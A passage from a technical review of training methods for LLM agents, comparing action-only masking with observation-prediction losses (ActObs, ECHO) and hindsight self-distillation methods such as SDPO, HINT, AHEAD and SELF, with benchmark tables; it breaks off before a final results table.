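Observations can also be so long that their loss outweighs the loss on actions. But the trainer can give them a lower weight, as ECHO does, so their length doesn't necessarily justify excluding them from the loss.

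The remaining objection is that a deployed agent never has to produce observations, so learning to predict them wastes training. The same reasoning would count against much of pre-training. For example, a model learns much of what it knows about history by predicting text such as encyclopedias, which it never has to recite when it answers questions. Whether such prediction also helps in fine-tuning is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it for users' prompts, which a chat assistant never has to write either.

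### A parallel in chat training

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and other models with the loss on both the instruction and the answer, leaving out only the fixed tokens of the chat template. They compared this with ordinary answer-only training on 18 language tasks and three tests of open-ended writing.

| Training data | Mean of 18 tasks, answers only | Mean of 18 tasks, both | AlpacaEval 1.0, answers only | AlpacaEval 1.0, both |
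|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat (13,533 examples) | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k (2,996 examples) | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| LIMA (1,030 examples) | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. The score more than doubled on the first dataset and didn't change on the last. Shi and colleagues found the largest benefits where instructions were long and answers short, or where there were few examples. They argue that a model trained on a few short answers soon overfits by memorizing them, and that the extra loss on the instructions slows this down. Models trained on both instructions and answers had a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new examples, and their answers resembled the training answers less.

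This explanation doesn't require the model to understand users any better. If it carries over to agents, predicting observations could help in the same way, even if it teaches the agent little about its environment. The explanation also suggests that training on the masked text will bring little immediate benefit in large datasets where that text is no longer than the rest. The 50,000 terminal trajectories that Zhang and colleagues used are one such dataset, since observations make up less than half of the tokens.

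Even for chat, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found no comprehensive comparison of loss choices in earlier work. It provides one by comparing 525 models trained with different weights on prompts and responses.

### ActObs: the same data with a different mask

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most thorough test of the mask in agent fine-tuning. Their method, ActObs, puts the observations into the SFT loss:

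$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda\,|O|}$$

$A$ and $O$ are the positions of the action and observation tokens. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary action-only SFT. ActObs uses $\lambda = 1$, which weights observation and action tokens equally. The data, the model and the number of steps stay the same.

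Zhang and colleagues used the same models, trajectories and GRPO stage as in their rerun of ECHO. GRPO still masked the observations, so any effect of ActObs on this stage had to come from the starting weights. As a control for timing, they also trained a sequential version, with one pass on observations only and then one on actions only. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0, in percent, with 16 attempts per task:

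| Model | Loss in SFT | SFT pass@1 | SFT pass@16 | GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@4 | GRPO pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| | ActObs | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| | observations, then actions | 4.4 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | actions only | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| | ActObs | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 19.3 | 27.0 |
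| | observations, then actions | 8.3 | 24.7 | 11.9 | 19.3 | 23.6 |

After SFT, the three 4B models are practically equal, and at 8B ActObs is slightly behind. ActObs gains an advantage only after GRPO. At 4B, its pass@1 is then 1.6 points higher than that of action-only training, a difference of nearly three times the standard error. At 8B, ActObs is still behind on single attempts but ahead when the agent has 16 attempts.

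With 8B models, GRPO produced 175 successes on 21 tasks when it started from action-only SFT and 156 successes on 24 tasks when it started from ActObs. GRPO made the action-only model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, but that model's pass@16 fell by 1.1 points, while the ActObs model's rose by 4.5 points.

The lead of 3.4 points at pass@16 amounts to three tasks. Only ActObs solved five of the tasks, and only the action-only model solved two others. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 45% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The 4B result on aider-polyglot, the set of code-editing tasks, is stronger. ActObs reached a pass@1 of 13.9% after GRPO, compared with 9.7% for the action-only model, although it had been slightly worse before GRPO (1.0% against 1.4%). At 8B, its lead on these tasks was only 1.5 points. As in the ECHO comparisons, the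 standard errors don't cover differences between training runs.

### What action-only training removes

To find out what the mask changes, Zhang and colleagues computed two gradients at intervals during SFT, using 256 trajectories held out from training. One gradient gives the direction that would most improve how well the model predicts actions, and the other does the same for observations. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the directions agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

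Before training, the cosine between the action and observation gradients was 0.83, so learning from actions would also have improved the prediction of observations. The cosine fell to about 0 within the first 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, and from then on action-only training no longer improved the prediction of observations. By the end, the action-only model's observation gradient was about 41 times as large as its action gradient, so the model had fitted the actions but still had a lot to learn about the observations. With ActObs, the ratio stayed near 0.5.

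Action-only SFT also made the model worse at predicting most of the text in held-out terminal output. Training with ActObs instead improved these predictions. The largest gain was on the fixed header that opens every reply, but predictions of error lines, shell prompts and other variable text also improved. In the ECHO experiments, GRPO alone barely changed the model's ability to predict terminal output, so the decline seems to come from imitation.

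The gradient analysis fits the similar scores after SFT, because when two gradients are at right angles, a small step that improves predictions leaves the loss on actions almost unchanged. But it also counts against the simplest explanation of why prediction helps, which is that a better forecast of the terminal's reply directly improves the next command. If ActObs helps, it probably does so by preserving something that GRPO can use later.

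### Entropy and exploration

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ActObs preserves a wider choice of commands. They measure this with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. For the 8B models, the average entropy after GRPO was 0.779 with ActObs and 0.716 with action-only training. GRPO also moved the ActObs model less far from its starting point than it moved the action-only model.

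The extra uncertainty appeared mostly late in a command, where the agent fills in options, numbers and file paths. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default memory. A successful ActObs attempt tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes. The lower-entropy models never tried this sequence.

More randomness doesn't produce the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues raised the action-only model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched that of ActObs. The model solved no additional tasks, and its scores changed by at most 0.7 points. Agents trained with ECHO had higher entropy than ActObs but a lower pass@16. Language models acting as judges found about the same number of distinct strategies in successful attempts for every method, between 1.5 and 1.9 per solved task. So the ActObs model varied the details of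 its commands more but didn't use more strategies.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how far this goes. The table gives the 8B results in percent. The second column is an estimate of how much of the loss falls on actions, given that observations are 45% of the tokens:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on actions | SFT pass@1 | SFT pass@4 | GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.2 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
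| 0.05 | 96% | 9.0 | 18.0 | 11.4 | 21.3 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 9.3 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 55% | 7.9 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 38% | 8.1 | 14.6 | not tested | not tested |

The concern that observations will outweigh actions in training is partly justified. After SFT, pass@4 falls when the loss weight on observations is high, though the drop is negligible at weights of 0.25 or below. After GRPO, agents trained with a higher weight solve more tasks within eight attempts but fewer on a single attempt. A team whose agent gets only one try at each task might reasonably prefer to mask observations from the loss.

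### The controls

The appendix of the ActObs paper compares further versions of SFT on the 8B model. These are their scores before any GRPO:

| Loss in SFT | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Actions only, two passes | 9.3 | 17.0 |
| ActObs | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| Observations only | 0 | 0 |
| Actions, then observations only | 0 | 0 |
| ActObs with observations from other trajectories | 3.7 | 9.0 |
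| ActObs with unrelated production logs | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| ActObs without repeated and routine lines | 7.2 | 13.5 |

Models trained on observations alone solved no tasks, whereas the untrained model solved 2.7% of attempts. Even a model that had already learned to act scored zero after a pass of training on observations. Predicting observations can therefore only supplement training on actions. The zeros are also consistent with the fear that models will invent tool output, but the models may instead have written commands that the harness couldn't read, and the scores don't distinguish the two. When the two losses were combined, neither problem was common enough to ruin the scores.

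Shuffling the observations between trajectories more than halved pass@1. This paired commands with realistic but unrelated output, and the model repeated its last command after 76% of errors. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the pairing of action and reply matters. But replacing the observations with unrelated production logs did no harm compared with ActObs. The model could probably identify the logs as irrelevant and ignore them, which it couldn't do with shuffled terminal output. The shuffled run therefore shows that misleading replies hurt performance, but it doesn't show that correct replies help.

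Zhang and colleagues left a larger gap in the evidence by scoring the shuffled and unrelated-log models only after SFT. The advantage of ActObs appears only after GRPO, so these controls can't show whether that advantage depends on real observations. If a model trained on unrelated logs gained as much from GRPO as the ActObs model, the benefit would look like the reduced overfitting that Shi and colleagues describe.

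Two controls did go through GRPO, and both suggest that the end of SFT is the important part. The sequential version was trained on as many observations as ActObs but finished with a pass on actions only, and its pass@16 after GRPO was no better than that of the action-only model. Another version used the ActObs loss for the first 100 steps and then switched to actions only. Its pass@8 after GRPO was 19.1%, below both ActObs (23.6%) and plain action-only training (21.0%). A few hundred steps with the usual mask seem to remove whatever ActObs adds, which fits the finding that action-only training erodes the ability to predict observations.

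### Why the mask is still there

A team that tried ActObs and ran the usual checks would probably have dropped it. After SFT, the 8B model scores 1.3 points lower than with the mask, and its training reward during GRPO ends up the same. The benefit appears only in the finished model, on new tasks and with many attempts per task. In 2023, *FireAct* also found no consistent effect, but it tested only fine-tuning, with a search tool that returned short snippets.

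Training a model to predict observations also adds a loss weight that has to be tuned, whereas masking them needs no tuning. The ECHO runs showed that too high a weight can cause problems.

Training software makes masking the environment's replies the easiest choice. It usually keeps a list that marks the model's own tokens with ones and all others with zeros, and in reinforcement learning the trainer applies the policy gradient wherever it finds a one. Changing the zeros to ones for observations therefore applies the policy gradient to them, which worked badly in Search-R1. Training the model to predict observations instead requires a second list or a separate weight for each token, as in Wolfe's code for combining the two losses. The change is simpler in SFT because both kinds of token use the same loss, but a setting that trains on everything may also include the prompts.

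Current guides still teach the rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning from November, calls masking tool results and retrieved passages "non-negotiable", on the grounds that training would otherwise reinforce text the model never chose. The documentation of verl and rLLM describes the same mask. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an even narrower SFT loss for one version of its model, which learns only from the last assistant turn of each training sample, including the reasoning in that turn.

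The exceptions so far are mostly research projects, such as Meta's Code World Model and the ECHO loss in Microsoft's tools for OpenEnv. These examples come from open libraries and published models, so they do not show how the largest laboratories train their commercial agents.

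## Can error messages and tool replies show the agent what it should have done?

A prediction loss trains an agent to expect `KeyError: 'date'` after it runs `report.py`, but doesn't show which command would have been better. A model that has read the traceback can often name one. Hindsight self-distillation therefore trains the agent towards the commands it would have preferred after reading the reply, even though it has to act before the reply arrives.

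Methods that use only the text of error messages and tool replies have produced modest gains so far. The gains are larger when the method adds something, such as a written diagnosis or a prediction loss, but several of these additions require extra resources, and showing the model too much information can make the agent perform worse.

### Scoring the same action twice

The method uses one model in two roles. The student sees what the agent saw when it acted. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its context. An update has four steps:

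1. The student acts, and the environment replies.
2. The trainer puts the reply into the teacher's prompt.
3. The trainer runs the teacher over the student's original action tokens and records the probabilities it gives to every possible token at each position. The teacher writes nothing new.
4. The trainer changes the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The usual loss is

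$$L_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, a_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid h, f, a_{<t})\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $h$ is the history before the action, $a_{<t}$ is the part of the action before position $t$, and $f$ is the feedback. The teacher's weights, $\bar\theta$, stay fixed during the update. The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

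In the first turn of the CSV task, the agent ran `python report.py` and got the traceback. Suppose that only three words could have begun this command:

| First word | Student | Teacher, with the traceback | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python` | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.25 |
| `cat` | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.41 |
| `head` | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.61 |

The KL divergence at this position is 0.63 nats. The update makes `python` less likely and `cat` and `head`, which print a file or its first lines, more likely. After `python`, the file name is the obvious continuation with or without the traceback, so the student and teacher assign it similar probabilities and the update barely changes the student's. An agent trained this way would tend to look at a table before running a script on it, which would have saved a turn here.

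The last column has the same role as the advantage in GRPO, but its value varies by token. GRPO gave every action in this failed rollout the same −0.38. Self-distillation also needs only one attempt and a reply, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts to compare.

The method needs a reply that contains information. In the third turn, the edit to line 4 succeeded without a message, so the teacher can add almost nothing, and the update can't correct the agent's failure to change line 5.

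### SDPO on programming problems

The best-known version of the method is self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues presented in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026). In their coding experiments, the model writes a complete program, and the environment returns feedback like that of a programming-contest site. For example, it might report a division by zero, its line number and the input that caused it.

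If another program in the same group passed, the teacher's prompt includes that program. If none did, the prompt includes the error message. A successful attempt serves as its own reference.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many generated programs. The paper describes splitting the tests but not the problems. A random half of the tests supplied the feedback during training, and all of the tests determined the score. The model therefore apparently trained on the same problems it was later scored on, so the result is weak evidence about new problems.

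A second set of experiments did test the models on held-out questions. The models answered science questions and chose tool calls. The environment returned only a reward, so the teacher's extra information was a successful attempt from the same group of attempts. Across these tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

To find out which feedback matters, Hübotter and colleagues varied the teacher's context in the coding experiment:

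| Teacher's context | Teacher before training | Student after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the failed program | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With only the environment's text as context, the student reached 39.9%, about the same as GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. Most of SDPO's lead depends on combining this text with successful attempts, which require a verifier and several rollouts per problem to find. The two complement each other, probably because successful attempts exist only for problems the model can sometimes solve, while error messages are also available for problems it never solves.

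Adding the student's failed program to the prompt made the results worse. The teacher then stayed close to that program, and the student's choices became less varied.

When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's weights into a single number per program, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less. The gain therefore comes partly from weighting each token separately and partly from the content of the feedback.

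SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its context. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Mixing SDPO and GRPO advantages helped Qwen3-0.6B considerably but slightly hurt the 8B model. Ideally, a dense signal would help weak models most, since they learn the least from rewards, but SDPO helped them least.

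The teacher must also change slowly or not at all. When it always used the student's latest weights, the student's accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 49.3% with one whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's.

The extra work is a second pass over existing text, which takes much less computation than writing new text. A training step can still take longer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, cites a comparison at equal budget in which a step took 20.6 seconds with a closely related method and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

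Because SDPO can learn from failures, it can also work on a single problem that the model has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues chose problems on which the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of succeeding in 64 attempts, and updated the model after every failure. With these updates, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

### Second attempts and critiques

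SDPO's teacher only scores what the student wrote. A more literal use of hindsight is to let the model try again and learn from the result. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge writes a critique of each answer, and the model then answers again with the critique in view. The paper's RLTF-SD method trains the model to give the second answer on the first try, without seeing the critique.

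The weight on each second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right and the critiques lead to a correct second answer every time. Each second answer then gets a weight of 0.75, so the model can learn from its corrections even when they always work. GRPO would instead subtract the average reward of the second answers, which would give them all a weight of 0.

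A second method, RLTF-FM, keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a loss for predicting the critique. It resembles the observation-prediction loss in ECHO, with a critique in place of terminal output. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the table gives the accuracy of its first answers, with no critique available:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
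|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Training with GRPO on both answers did not improve the model's first answers on these tests. Seeing the critiques in context did not by itself teach the model to do without them.

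Predicting critiques beat learning from corrected answers in all three rows, but did worse on creative writing. This is encouraging for prediction as a training signal, but critiques are unusually useful to predict because they identify the mistake. The judge, Qwen3-235B, was almost 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. RLTF-SD did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

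### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent's mistake and the error message it causes can be several turns apart, or concern different parts of the same command. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the shop tasks in τ-bench. The agent should have asked the customer for a name. Instead it made one up and called a tool that looks up customers by name and postal code. The tool replied that it had found no such user.

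A teacher given only this reply disagrees with the agent about the invented name, although the mistake was to call the tool at all. Liu and colleagues measured where the teacher and the agent disagreed, across all turns in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool. When the teacher was given the tool's reply, 2.2% of the disagreement was on the tool's name, 39.8% was on its arguments, and the rest was on the agent's reasoning.

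Their method, first called HERO and later HINT, adds a diagnosis by having the model reread the whole rollout once it ends, including the outcome, and write a short comment on each turn. The teacher for a given turn sees the comment on that turn, the reply and the outcome, but none of the agent's later actions. With this context, the share of the disagreement that fell on the tool's name rose to 37.6%.

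Qwen3-4B solved 27.2% of the shop tasks before training. Self-distillation from tool replies alone raised this to 30.4%, GRPO to 33.2% and HINT to 34.9%. On WebShop, the model started at 21.8% and reached 37.5% with self-distillation, 65.0% with GRPO and 68.8% with HINT. HINT used one rollout per task, compared with GRPO's eight, and about half as much GPU time as GRPO.

One of the researchers checked 75 of the model's comments by hand and found that about a third were wrong or empty. The method still works despite these errors because a wrong comment only shifts the teacher's probabilities for one turn. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the agent to copy the corrected actions in the comments, it reached only 29.1%.

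*AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar observation about ALFWorld. The game describes the result of a sensible action, which is enough to confirm the choice, but it often replies only "Nothing happens" after a mistake. AHEAD therefore has a language model read each failed rollout, identify the decisive errors and write a hint for each, such as which table to visit first. The teacher sees the game's reply at every step, and also sees the hint at steps with a decisive error.

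AHEAD keeps GRPO's advantage instead of training the student directly towards the teacher. It strengthens or weakens the advantage slightly for each token, depending on whether the teacher's output counts against that token. The reward alone determines the direction of the update. With the published settings, the adjustment starts at no more than 10% and shrinks to zero during training, so the −0.38 in the CSV task could only move to between −0.42 and −0.34.

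With this small change, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 81.2% under GRPO, and on 83.6% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.6%. But the scores for GRPO and the other comparison methods come from an earlier paper, so differences in setup could account for part of the gap.

### Learning from users' replies

For a chat assistant, the user's next message is the closest thing to an environment's reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) puts this message directly into the teacher's context. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant doesn't comply, and the user repeats that the answer should be only YES or NO. With this complaint in its context, the model gives lower probabilities to the words that broke the instruction, and the update makes those words less likely.

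Many replies contain no such correction. A user who writes "thanks, looks good" has judged the answer without suggesting a change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a judge model to score every turn as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a hint for the teacher. A single loss combines GRPO on the scores with self-distillation on the hints.

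They tested this on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Language models played the users, who were a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a simple preference, such as wanting comments on homework to sound friendly. The agent counted as having learned a preference once its first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. This took 10.3 sessions on average with the combined loss, 14.1 with the scores alone and 29.7 with self-distillation alone. Hints were too rare for self-distillation to work well by itself. Real users have less consistent preferences and don't always complain, so learning from them would probably take more sessions.

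The methods differ in how much they need beyond the rollout:

| Method | Extra context for the teacher | What it needs besides the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO with error text only | the environment's reply | nothing |
| SDPO in full | the reply or a successful attempt | a verifier and several attempts |
| Self-distillation from user messages | the user's next message | nothing |
| HINT | reply, outcome and diagnosis | a verifier, and text that the model itself writes |
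| AHEAD | reply and hints on errors | a verifier, several attempts and a model that analyses failures |
| OpenClaw-RL | a hint drawn from the reply | a judge model |
| RLTF-SD | a critique | a judge model, a reward and a second attempt |

AHEAD, OpenClaw-RL and RLTF need extra compute because another model has to read the rollouts and comment on them. In OpenClaw-RL, the judge can be as small as the agent, but it still has to run on every turn. HINT calls no outside model, but writing a comment on each turn takes far more compute than scoring existing text. Only the versions that use a raw reply get their signal with just a second pass over the rollout.

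### When a better-informed teacher misleads

More information in the teacher's context doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues also gave the teacher a complete successful rollout of the same task, recorded from another model. This is more informative than any error message, yet the trained agent solved only 22.5% of the shop tasks and 17.4% of the WebShop tasks, both more than four points below the untrained model's scores. A 30-billion-parameter model also got worse on every test.

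The CSV task shows how this can happen. A successful rollout contains the edit from `date` to `order_date`. With that rollout in its context, the teacher might favour making the edit in the first turn, before the student has seen the column names. Training would then push the student to edit the file using a name it can't know. On the next task, where the column might be called `day`, editing first and guessing the name would do harm.

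Researchers call this leakage of privileged information. Ordinary replies can cause a weaker form of it. The agent's second command, `head -1 sales.csv`, printed the column names `order_date,region,amount`. A teacher that already has these names in its context doesn't need to print them again, so it may lower the probability of `head`, even though that was the right command. This problem is most likely with commands that only gather information, because they are useless once the answer is known. HINT avoids part of the problem by hiding later actions from the teacher, although Liu and colleagues found that some of the model's comments still relied on facts from later turns.

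The student can also learn to sound as confident as the teacher. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The model used 183 of them per solution when working alone, and 9 when it had a full solution in its context. Its answers also shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

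These words often appear when a model is uncertain about a step and tries another. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of the short, correct solutions, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 unguided solutions instead left it at 51.0%. Training using SDPO with full solutions as context lowered the score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the reasoning was removed from the solutions, leaving only the final write-up.

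SDPO's shorter answers had looked like an advantage in the earlier science experiments, where accuracy also rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks. In their account, a model can do without expressing uncertainty on a narrow set of similar questions because it has learned what to do, but it needs to express uncertainty on unfamiliar problems.

This evidence comes from teachers that could see a solution. A traceback reveals much less, so it should suppress doubt less, but these experiments did not test that in agents. The result is still a concern for terminal work, because an agent that stops checking its assumptions will miss errors like the one in line 5.

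The loss itself can also cause trouble. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that moving towards a better teacher can lower the student's average reward. DAgger is an older imitation-learning method in which an expert gives advice on the situations that the learner itself reaches. They describe a case with three possible actions, and the following numbers illustrate it:

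| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 69% |
| Bad | 0 | 15% | 49% | 23% |
| Average reward | | 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.43 |

The KL loss most strongly reduces the probability of the mediocre action, which the student chooses far more often than the teacher does. Much of that probability moves to the bad action. If the teacher stayed fixed and training ran to convergence, the student would reach the teacher's 0.505. In practice the teacher often changes along with the student, so this isn't guaranteed.

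Agrawal and colleagues propose swapping the roles in the loss, so that the teacher's probabilities weight the terms:

$$L = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

A small step on this loss moves every probability the same fraction of the way toward the teacher's, so a better teacher always improves the student at first. In the example, moving a tenth of the way gives an average reward of 0.456.

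Their second criticism is that the usual update misses delayed effects. It compares student and teacher one token at a time and doesn't trace later disagreements back to the earlier choice that led to them. Their method, DistIL, also takes those later disagreements into account when it updates the earlier choice. It generally did better than SDPO on science questions, and its scores were steadier over long training runs.

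Robert and Qader consider loss of variety in the model's reasoning the central danger of self-distillation, and they say its remedies are still disputed. They also warn that measured gains may be unreliable, because AIME has only 30 questions and Qwen models can improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the training signal is random. They recommend controls in which the teacher receives empty or random information. The closest control in the agent experiments is a teacher in HINT that received only whether the rollout had succeeded. It raised success on the shop tasks from 27.2% to 28.2%, compared with 30.4% for a teacher that received tool replies, so the replies helped a little.

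### Conditioning and predicting together

A reply can serve as context for the teacher or as a target for the model to predict. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, tested both uses separately and together in October. Their method, SELF, adds the two losses:

$$L_{\text{SELF}} = 0.2\, L_{\text{env}} + 1.0\, L_{\text{SD}}$$

$L_{\text{env}}$ is a prediction loss on the environment's reply, as in ECHO, but with a separate prompt for the prediction. $L_{\text{SD}}$ is the self-distillation loss with the same reply in the teacher's context. Neither uses a reward, a judge or a demonstration.

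The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B on the τ-bench shop tasks and on AppWorld:

| Training | τ-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 16.7% |
| Prediction alone | 20.1% | 5.5% |
| Self-distillation alone | 29.4% | not reported |
| SDPO with replies only | 30.4% | 20.2% |
| SDPO with ground truth and success labels | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| GRPO, with rewards | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| SELF | 38.7% | 32.1% |

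Training with the prediction loss alone made the agent worse than no training. This agrees with the AWS experiments, where models trained only on observations solved nothing. The self-distillation loss alone added about two points. Together, the two losses added 11.5 points and beat GRPO without using rewards. With Qwen3-8B, SELF reached 43.2% on τ-bench, compared with 39.1% for GRPO.

Guo and colleagues explain this by the quality of the teacher. They tested it by giving it a free trial at every step. The student made a move, the environment replied, and the researchers then restored the earlier state and let the teacher act with the reply in its context. The weight on prediction made a large difference:

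| Weight on prediction | Student | Teacher with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 30.1% |
| 0.1 | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| 0.2 | 38.7% | 46.7% |
| 0.5 | 35.7% | 44.0% |
| 1.0 | 34.2% | 44.8% |

Without the prediction loss, seeing the reply in advance hardly helped the teacher, so the student had little to learn from it. With the loss, the teacher scored 8 to 13 points higher than the student. Learning to predict replies seems to have made the model better at using them. The teacher and student share most of their weights, so a better student would also raise the teacher's score, but that wouldn't explain why the gap between them widened.

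Learning to do the task also helped the agent predict replies. Another language model judged whether the agent's predictions matched the real replies on a fixed set of τ-bench steps. The untrained model was right 32% of the time, the model trained only to predict 37%, and SELF 73%. Training on prediction alone may have helped surprisingly little because each model learned from its own rollouts, and an agent that gets worse at its task also collects less useful replies to learn from.

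In another test, the agent practised predicting replies on one rollout and learned in hindsight from a different one. Its success rate on τ-bench was 36.6%, compared with 38.6% when both losses used the same rollout. Most of the gain therefore came from practising prediction in general rather than from applying both losses to the same rollout, although each version was trained only once.

SELF also took less compute than GRPO, which needs several rollouts for every task. The main experiments took 16.4 GPU-hours with SELF, 11.8 with SDPO and 41.2 with GRPO.

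SELF's 5.4-point lead over GRPO on τ-bench calls for caution because it amounts to only about six of the 115 test tasks. The baselines may also have been scored differently from SELF. For the untrained 4B model and both versions of SDPO, the τ-bench scores and average numbers of turns are identical to those Liu and colleagues report for HINT, and the GRPO scores differ by only 0.1 points. But Liu and colleagues describe their scores as averages over four attempts, while Guo and colleagues describe theirs as pass@4, which is normally higher. If the baselines are averages and SELF's own score is pass@4, the comparison is biased in SELF's favor.

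The tests with different loss weights don't depend on those baselines. In these tests, adding the prediction loss to self-distillation raised the result from 29.4% to 38.7%, while using the prediction loss alone lowered it to 20.1%.

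## Can an agent make its own prediction targets?

In ECHO and SELF, the agent predicts the replies to commands that it ran to solve a task, so its prediction targets cover only what those commands revealed. In the CSV task, an agent that always starts with `python report.py` gets plenty of practice predicting tracebacks but none predicting what `head` would print.

An agent can influence its own prediction targets in several ways. It can try extra actions to see what they do, and learn to predict the outcomes. It can write the question, or even the answer, that it then trains on. It can write reasoning before a piece of text and receive a reward if the reasoning makes the text easier to predict. So far, these methods work well when something outside the model, such as a game or a Python interpreter, determines the right answer, but training has often made the model worse when it supplies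 the answer itself.

### Trying actions to see what happens

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations and branch off from them:

1. The trainer takes one state from a demonstration, along with the expert's action.
2. The agent, before any training, proposes several other actions for the same state.
3. The trainer runs each of these actions from that state and records the environment's reply.

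Suppose the expert in the CSV task begins with `head -1 sales.csv`, and the agent proposes `python report.py`. The trainer runs both commands from the same starting point and gets the column names from the first and the traceback from the second.

The method can use these outcomes in two ways. Implicit world modeling trains the agent to predict the environment's reply to each action, with the usual cross-entropy loss, and then fine-tunes it on the expert's actions. Self-reflection gives the agent all the outcomes and prompts it to explain why the expert's action was better. It then trains the agent to produce that explanation and the expert's action without being given the outcomes. In the example, the explanation might be that the script would crash and wouldn't show which columns exist.

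Demonstrations alone never show what happens after an almost correct action. In one τ-bench example, the agent mistakenly added "and" to a tool's name, calling `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, and got the reply that no such action exists.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Besides those already described, these included TravelPlanner (planning trips within a budget), BFCLv3 (calling functions over several turns), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and WebArena-Lite (using websites). Every method had the same number of training updates. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) for SearchQA and success rates for the rest, in percent:

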